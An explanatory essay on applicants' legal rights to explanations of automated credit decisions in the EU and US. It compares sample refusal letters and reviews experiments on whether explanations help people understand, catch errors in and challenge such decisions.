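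The word "actually" matters to engineers because it rules out a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The lender therefore needs evidence that its explanations are faithful. If the Vienna court confirms that the result D&B sent CK differed from the one that counted against her, D&B also has to explain why.

Before the CJEU's ruling, courts often accepted less. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes rulings in Amsterdam and Austria that required only the general weights a model gives its factors across all cases. Such weights can mislead. For example, income may account for half of a model's weight overall while credit history decides a particular case. General weights alone are probably no longer enough, since the explanation has to show how the organisation used this person's data to reach this result.

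When a loan officer makes the final decision, the lender can argue that it wasn't solely automated and so falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. An earlier CJEU ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, limited that argument. As Górski explains, producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case therefore stays within Article 22 if the officer simply follows the recommendation on the screen, but may fall outside it if the officer really weighs the evidence. The rules could also change, because a draft regulation that would amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026) in *AI Act*.

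### Consumer credit and Article 86

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive avoids most of this argument. Under Article 18(8), a borrower can ask for human intervention whenever assessing her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the decision. That intervention includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision. The directive, which doesn't cover mortgages, requires member states to apply these rules through their own laws from 20 November 2026.

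Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. Anyone affected by a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III is entitled to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. As with the directive, the decision need not be fully automated.

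Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. This seems correct for an ordinary personal loan. Article 86 is likely to matter more to rejected job and university applicants, since they have no equivalent of the directive.

When Article 86 applies is less clear than it looks. The July 2026 postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general date in the consolidated text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives as 2 August 2026. Nobody appears to have disputed this date publicly, but two other provisions may leave the right with almost no effect before December 2027:

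- **Classification.** The rule that makes the systems in Annex III "high-risk" is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until 2 December 2027, a deployer could argue that no system is yet high-risk in the legal sense.
- **Systems already in use.** Under the amended Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the postponed date. Operators include deployers. Read literally, this exempts every system now in use from Article 86, and many of them for years to come.

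There is a reasonable argument against the literal reading. The European Union's published recital on this exemption is about letting suppliers keep selling an unchanged product without new requirements or certification. A deployer can explain a decision without redesigning anything, so a court might decide that the exemption was not meant to remove the right to an explanation. Until one does, an applicant should rely first on the GDPR and the credit directive, and cite Article 86 as well. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025), available on its website, includes a model request that people can adapt.

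### American refusal notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires these to be the principal reasons for the refusal. Lenders usually comply with an "adverse action notice" that lists a few of them.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in a 2022 circular that a lender had to give the precise reasons for a refusal even if its model was too opaque for the lender to identify them accurately. A lender that couldn't find the reasons therefore couldn't lawfully use the model. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), a lender also couldn't tick the closest reason on Regulation B's sample forms if it wasn't the real one.

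Both circulars are on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list, among 67 documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. Krieg DeVault summarises the bureau's general policy as reissuing lawful guidance only where that would reduce the compliance burden. The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, and neither has an exception for complex models. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons is therefore still breaking the law, but it no longer has the bureau's guidance on how the law applies to an opaque model, and the bureau has shown less interest in the subject. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents borrowers' interests, responded with a paper on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn documents.

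The American duty is narrower than the European one in an important respect. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender must disclose its actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to repaying a loan, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

### Three letters to the same applicant

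Suppose the lender counts debts above £12,000 as high and a missed payment as recent for 12 months. The loan applicant owes £14,200. The first letter ranks her debt, missed payment and short employment by their SHAP values.

> We have declined your application. The main reasons, in order of importance, were:
>
> 1. Recent missed payment
> 2. Amount of existing debt
> 3. Length of employment

All of this is accurate, at least when the method compares her with someone to whom none of the three facts applies. But she can't undo the first reason, so she may well conclude that nothing can be done. The debt comes second and has no figure beside it, although lowering it by £2,200 would be enough. The third reason may persuade her to stay in a job she wants to leave, though staying wouldn't help. If the record of a missed payment is wrong, she at least knows it exists, but if she has several accounts,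 she may not know which to check.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey of the law, adopts Edwards and Veale's (2017) point that an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object. The first letter meets that test only in part. It would probably satisfy American law but probably not the CJEU, since it is only slightly more informative than telling CK that her data had equal weight.

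The second letter is a counterfactual explanation.

> We have declined your application, which an automated system assessed. We would have approved it if your debts had been £12,000 or less. They are £14,200. We would also have approved it if our records had shown no missed payment in the past 12 months. They show that we did not receive the £85 due on 1 October for your account ending 417. More time in your current job would not have changed the decision.

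Now she can act on either reason. If she paid the £85, she can prove it with her bank statement for 1 October. If she didn't, she knows how much debt to pay off. She also knows that waiting in her job wouldn't help.

The CJEU suggested that this kind of information could be enough. But the letter doesn't tell her where to send the bank statement, or whether the £12,000 limit will still apply once she has paid off the debt. It also doesn't mention that the missed payment will stop counting in October.

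The third letter states the rule and how to appeal.

> We decline a loan when our system predicts a chance of default above 20%, and it predicted 45% for you. The prediction goes above 20% only for people who have debts of more than £12,000 and have also missed a payment in the past 12 months. Our records show that you owe £14,200, and that we did not receive £85 due on 1 October for your account ending 417. If you reduce your debts to £12,000 or less by 30 September and your other details stay the same, we will approve a new application for the same amount, even if we have changed our system by then. After 1 October, this missed payment will no longer count against you. If a record is wrong, or if we should know something else about your situation, you can write to our review officer at the address below. She took no part in this decision, can overturn it, and will reply within 14 days.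 If you still disagree, you can complain to the financial ombudsman or the data protection authority.

This letter gives the applicant two more options. She can wait until October if she doesn't need the money yet. She can also raise something the model has no input for, such as having been in hospital when the payment was due. Rerunning the model would only produce 45% again, so the review officer needs the authority to override its result. Without that authority, the officer can correct wrong records but can't help someone whose records are right and whose case is unusual.

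The third letter also requires the most from the lender, which has to pay a review officer and keep a promise that may outlast its model. The lender can state the rule only because "high debt and a recent missed payment" matches the network's decision in all eight possible cases. A network with hundreds of inputs may have no rule short enough for a letter. The lender could then send the second letter with the promise and the appeal added, which would still give her most of what she needs. A lender that uses a readable model can state the real rule, though the rule may still need shortening.

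### Reasons for telling applicants less

Lenders send the first letter instead of the third mainly because of gaming, secrecy and privacy. The ACM's answer to all three concerns is to restrict access to qualified and authorised people. This works well for the regulator's file. But the applicant isn't a qualified person in this sense, so for her own explanation she can rely only on the ACM's request that managers provide one.

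The three reasons are also weaker as objections to sending a letter than to publishing the model. Paying off £2,200 of debt isn't gaming if it makes her more likely to repay. The third letter does make gaming easier, because she could borrow the £2,200 from a relative and keep that debt off her record. A lender worried about this can ask where the money came from, which seems fairer than hiding the limit from everyone.

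Secrecy is a better argument against these letters, because anyone who collects enough of them can work out the model. But a single letter reveals very little, and a competitor willing to submit false applications could learn the same things without explanations. Privacy is hardly an argument against the letters, since they contain only the applicant's own data. It becomes relevant if she wants to check the lender's claims against other people's results, as the expert in CK's case proposed.

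The CJEU ruled that if an organisation believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A country also can't exclude access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law generally did. Under the GDPR's recitals, the person shouldn't be refused all information.

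This resembles the ACM's solution in that someone qualified sees what the public can't, but here the court or authority decides what to pass on to the affected person. The principle is good, but the process is slow. CK won her first ruling in 2019, and when the CJEU sent her case back to Vienna in 2025, she still had not received the explanation. Few people would pursue a case for more than five years over a €10 phone contract, so most will get whatever the organisation chooses to put in its first letter.

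### The letter beside the regulator's file

The third letter and the regulator's file describe the same refusal, but they answer mostly different questions.

| Question | Third letter | Regulator's file |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts about her did the lender use? | Yes | Yes, with the source of each record |
| Was the payment really missed? | She can check it against her bank statement | An investigator can trace it |
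| What would have changed the decision? | Yes | Yes, if someone reruns the model |
| Did the lender apply its own rule? | It states that it did | Yes, from the log and the stored model |
| Does the lender refuse young people more often? | No | Yes, from the results by age |
| How can she get the decision changed? | Yes | No |
| Would people like her have repaid? | No | No, because the lender refused them |
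| Is the rule justified? | No | No |

Each document can make up for the other's weaknesses. Only the applicant knows that she paid the £85, and a supervisor is unlikely to find one clerk's error, however much testing it does. Discovering that the lender treats young people unlawfully requires access to thousands of cases. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, says explanations under Article 86 should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights. That is too much to expect of a letter about one person, at least for discrimination. A lender could add its refusal rates by age, but the applicant would still need help to interpret them.

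The last row shows the most serious gap. The lender can show that it applied the 20% limit consistently and that its predictions were accurate for the people it accepted. Neither explains why the limit is 20% instead of 25%. That choice depends on how much money the lender is willing to lose and how many people it is willing to turn away who would have repaid. An £85 payment might be too small to count against anyone, even if it predicts default well. A better explanation method can't settle these questions, because they aren't about the model.

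CK's case has the same gap. The expert gave her date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. She has a right to an explanation, which may eventually show how D&B used them, but the CJEU wasn't asked to decide whether anyone should refuse a €10 contract on the basis of a person's address or sex.

Górski argues that the right to an explanation should cover this too. He distinguishes how a system reached a result from the reasons that would justify it under legal and social norms, and thinks an applicant should get both. He is right that explaining how the system reached the result isn't enough. But a justification alone is dangerous, because a lender can nearly always find a respectable reason for a refusal after the fact, as with the lender that cited an income limit its network had never used. The letter should therefore give the real reason first and then justify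 it.

The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive offers a standard for that defence by requiring lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate financial information that is "necessary and proportionate" to the loan. The lender could add a sentence such as "Of past borrowers with both high debt and a recent missed payment, 40 in 100 did not repay", if its records supported the figure. The applicant could then argue that those loans were made under older conditions, or that her debt is mostly a student loan and shouldn't count in the same way. The length of her employment would be harder to defend because it never changes a decision in the loan table, so the lender would have to explain why it needs to collect that information.

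## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

The letter that states the rule and how to appeal gives the applicant everything she needs to check the missed payment and plan her next step, but she may not do either. Researchers seldom test explanations on people. Fewer than 1% of explainable AI papers do so, according to the title of a paper cited in *Raising the Stakes* (2025). Existing experiments measure outcomes ranging from understanding a model to winning a dispute, and an explanation can improve one while making another worse.

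### Understanding the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and both versions gave practically identical predictions. Some participants could see the formula, while others saw only its predictions.

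Participants first had to guess what the model would predict. In the first two experiments, people who could see the two-fact formula guessed best, while those who could see the eight-fact formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed 438 people seven loan decisions by an opaque model, using one of six kinds of display for each person. People who saw LIME or SHAP charts scored about 39 to 41 on a comprehension test, compared with 24 for those who saw graphs of how the prediction changes as one fact changes.

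However, the test favoured the LIME and SHAP charts. Two of its three questions were about which facts mattered most and in which direction they pushed the decision, and those charts show both. The graphs might have done better if participants had been asked what would get the loan approved, which is what a declined applicant usually wants to know.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. How well they thought they understood the model had a correlation of only 0.33 with their test scores. Asking applicants "Was this explanation clear?" is therefore a weak substitute for checking what they learned from it.

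### Noticing mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in their experiment. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the formula took up so much attention that people overlooked the odd apartment. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. People also corrected the model better when they had made their own estimates before seeing its prediction. A lender could apply both findings by flagging unusual applications for its loan officers and asking for their view before showing them the prediction.

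Specialists also miss mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model of people's incomes and either SHAP or the graphs of an additive model. The exercise contained six common problems, and participants found 2.5 on average. For example, the researchers had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four participants noticed a problem. Another saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

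Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it as ready to use as the other participants did. About two-thirds of all participants gave it a favourable rating, though experienced people were less easily misled by the altered explanations. People read the additive model's graphs more accurately than SHAP's, which supports choosing a readable model. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which developed the additive tool, but they had registered this comparison in advance.

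The closest match to the loan letters is an experiment by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported in *Credit where credit is due* (2025). Consumers judged whether a lender's algorithm had contributed to a wrong decision. According to *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), each participant saw five credit card applications. Two of the decisions were correct. Of the other three, one used a wrong piece of data, one relied too much on a single fact, and one failed to consider a relevant fact.

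The experiment compared four letters. The first, a basic letter, listed the data held about the applicant, whether or not the algorithm had used it. The second listed only the data the algorithm had used, with the importance and effect of each item. The third added the averages for past applicants and the source of each item, and the fourth added the decision rule.

The type of letter significantly affected how well people judged the decisions, but the FCA found that the effect depended on the type of error. *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance industry body AFIA, reports that listing the data the algorithm used made wrong inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. Wrong inputs may have been harder to spot because a wrong figure stands out more among the applicant's other details, which only the basic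 letter included.

Participants welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025). That confidence was misplaced when the inputs were wrong. If a lender tested its letters by asking customers how confident they felt, it could choose a letter that made clerks' errors harder to find.

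### Following the model when it is right

Ideally, an explanation would make people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no sign of the first effect. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula gave estimates no closer to the model's than people who saw eight facts and no formula. They would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model's predictions.

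Even an empty explanation may be persuasive. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad, using an app that recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who got no explanation chose the salad. Four of the ten who got a real explanation did, as did four of the ten who got an empty one, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." With groups this small, the gap between none and four could be chance. But *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which used an assistant that teaches chess, also concludes that most explanations increase satisfaction whether or not they are good.

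An accurate explanation can also mislead people. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts every Black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. They showed 83 people eight of its predictions with different amounts of accurate but irrelevant detail, such as charts of the candidate's grades. People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also followed it more often when it was wrong.

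One of those details was the model's accuracy of 93.7%. Predicting that everybody would pass would have been right more often, 94.8% of the time. A lender that puts its model's accuracy in a letter should include a comparison like this, because a figure like 93.7% sounds impressive on its own.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who better understood which features mattered performed better with the AI system's help. But the explanation tools increased trust and the feeling of having understood, which partly explained why people relied on the system too much.

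### Judging a decision fair

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which clear, individual reasons made both human and machine decisions seem fairer and narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between them. But a decision can seem fairer without being fairer. Correll and colleagues' participants rated their model's fairness across races at 3.9 out of 7 when they saw little detail and 4.8 when they saw more, although the model discriminated just as much in both cases.

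Kaufman and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their loan model favoured men, and the better people understood it, the less they trusted it. The results are compatible because Kaufman and colleagues' displays showed that the model used the applicant's sex, while Correll and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would have exposed the bias. More information reduces misplaced trust if it reveals the model's flaws, but can otherwise increase it. Kaufman and colleagues also found that redesigning a display could make the bias less noticeable and raise trust without making the model any less biased. Someone other than the lender should therefore check what a display leaves out.

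One remedy is to report the bias directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this with 48 people who made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of its fairness. The explanations made decisions fairer. But the researchers generated the explanations with random numbers, so the study can't show whether a real tool would give the right warnings.

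How much people value an explanation depends on what is at stake. In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days on the question of whether AI systems should explain themselves even if that makes them less accurate. The juries belonged to a project by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, which the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) describes. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, give the votes:

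| System the jurors preferred | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

When the juries discussed transplants, one group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". For recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and wanted humans to be able to find biases in the system. These reasons also apply to a refused loan, although the juries didn't discuss credit.

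The organisers chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match real systems. On credit data, a readable model can come very close to the best opaque one, so a lender can't use the votes to justify an unexplained model. The votes also measured what jurors wanted, which may differ from what would have helped them. According to the Jefferson Center's *Citizens Juries on Artificial Intelligence*, the results informed guidance that the ICO and the Turing Institute were writing on explaining AI decisions.

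### Getting a decision changed

Very few studies measure whether explanations help people successfully challenge decisions. The experiments described so far collected participants' judgements or ratings, and none of the participants had been refused a loan.

There is little evidence about people who were actually refused. In April 2025, a man known as Mr J applied to HSBC for a £20,000 loan. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5705998* records that the bank declined him and gave his credit score as the reason. This led him to get a copy of his credit report, but the credit agency had no record of anything that would explain the refusal. HSBC then rejected his complaint.

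Most refused applicants don't get as far as Mr J. In a survey reported in Bankrate's *Nearly half of loan applicants have been rejected*, only 10% of them had asked the lender for an explanation, while 23% had worked on their credit score. A lender can't rely on applicants to ask, so the first letter has to contain the explanation they need.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) has the only figures on successful challenges. It covers 168 legal disputes over automated decisions, 120 of them resolved. Challengers with access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without it in 1 of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made no difference. Among challengers with access to evidence, the success rate was 94% whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

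These numbers can't establish that access to evidence wins cases. Stewart points out that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove and that strong cases may win both access and a favourable result. His definitions add to the problem because, in borderline cases, he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system and no access if their claims stayed general, and general claims usually lose anyway. Stewart also classified every case himself, and his tables give two different counts of resolved cases without access, 11 and 13.

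Still, his distinction between an explanation and evidence is useful. "Recent missed payment" is only an explanation, but an applicant who is also told the date, amount and account can use her bank statement as evidence.

Stewart wants to let refused applicants test the model with up to 50 altered versions of their own file. In his example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the required 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. A letter whose contents the employer chose would probably not have revealed this. The method is less useful against a clerk's error, because rerunning the model can show that the missed payment mattered but not that the payment was actually made. Fifty queries would also be more than enough to copy a model as small as the loan table, though Stewart argues that larger models are harder to copy.

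A letter that lists every reason may still not tell applicants how much they have to fix. In a benefits example from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), an applicant has to fix all three disqualifying problems. In the loan example, fixing either the debt or the missed payment is enough. A list of reasons looks the same in both cases, so the letter also has to state whether one change would be enough.

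### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict a model's output most easily when they could see its formula and the formula used only two facts. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affects people's ability to pick the more accurate of two models. Both findings can be true, because someone can know exactly what a model will predict without knowing whether the prediction is right.

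Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. Finding a wrong payment requires the applicant's records, while finding a bad rule requires the rule, so the same letter can help with one and not the other. Expertise gives some protection against nonsense explanations, but Kaur and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't make people check carefully. The effect of stakes is the hardest to judge. Someone who needs the loan may read the letter more closely than a paid participant, or may be too upset to read it properly. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) attributes differences in how explanations work to the social setting, how people think and who they are. A lender therefore needs to test its letters on people like its own applicants.

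### Testing a letter before release

A lender could recruit people who resemble its applicants, including some who were recently refused a loan, and pay them for correct answers. It would randomly give each person the current letter, the proposed one or an empty one such as "Your application did not meet our lending criteria." Eiband and colleagues suggest including an empty explanation because it separates the effect of the content from the effect of getting any explanation. Each participant would also get an invented bank statement, and half of the statements would show that the supposedly missed payment had arrived on time.

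No research establishes the right pass marks. These are reasonable starting points for a loan, and the lender should fix its own before seeing any results:

| Question or task | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| "What could you change to get this loan?" | At least 80% name a change that would work | Many plan to stay longer in their job |
| "Would one change be enough?" | At least 80% answer correctly | People think they have to fix everything, or stop too soon |
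| "Does the letter match your bank statement?" | The share reporting an error is at least 50 points higher when there is one | People object just as often to correct letters |
| "Write to the lender about this decision." | A reviewer who doesn't know which cases contain errors would overturn at least 80% of the wrong refusals that people spotted | Messages are too vague to act on, or go to the credit agency |
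| "How sure are you of your answers?" | People who are right are surer than people who are wrong | Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't |

The third row compares two groups because a letter can make people suspicious of correct records as well as wrong ones. Suppose 80% of one letter's readers object when the record is wrong and 70% object when it is right, while for another letter the figures are 65% and 15%. Readers of the first letter catch more errors, but they can barely tell a wrong record from a right one.

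People who receive the proposed letter should also score clearly higher than those who receive the empty one. With about 90 people per letter, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% correct. Detecting smaller differences takes far more people, and the FCA planned for 2,215 per group to detect a difference of 5 points. A lender should count missing answers as wrong, as the FCA did, because a letter hasn't helped someone who gave up on it. Satisfaction and trust are worth recording only as warning signs. If they rise while the other scores stay flat, the letter is reassuring people without informing them.

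These experiments used members of the public or data scientists, so they don't show whether regulators and auditors do any better. A lender can test this by planting errors in a copy of its regulator's file, as Kaur and colleagues did with their data, and asking an auditor who doesn't know about the errors to review the copy.

Once the system is in use, the lender can measure something the experiments leave out, which is how many mistaken refusals get corrected. Suppose it declines 10,000 people, rechecks 1,000 of those refusals at random and finds 20 mistakes. It probably made between 120 and 310 mistakes in total. If applicants got 30 refusals overturned, the letters and the appeal process together corrected at most about a quarter of the mistakes.

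The lender could also send each refused applicant one of two lawful versions of the letter, chosen at random, and count the successful challenges in each group. If the usual rate is 30 in 10,000, it would need about 8,000 refusals per version to detect a doubling. That is too many for most university studies, but a large lender could do it in the normal course of business.
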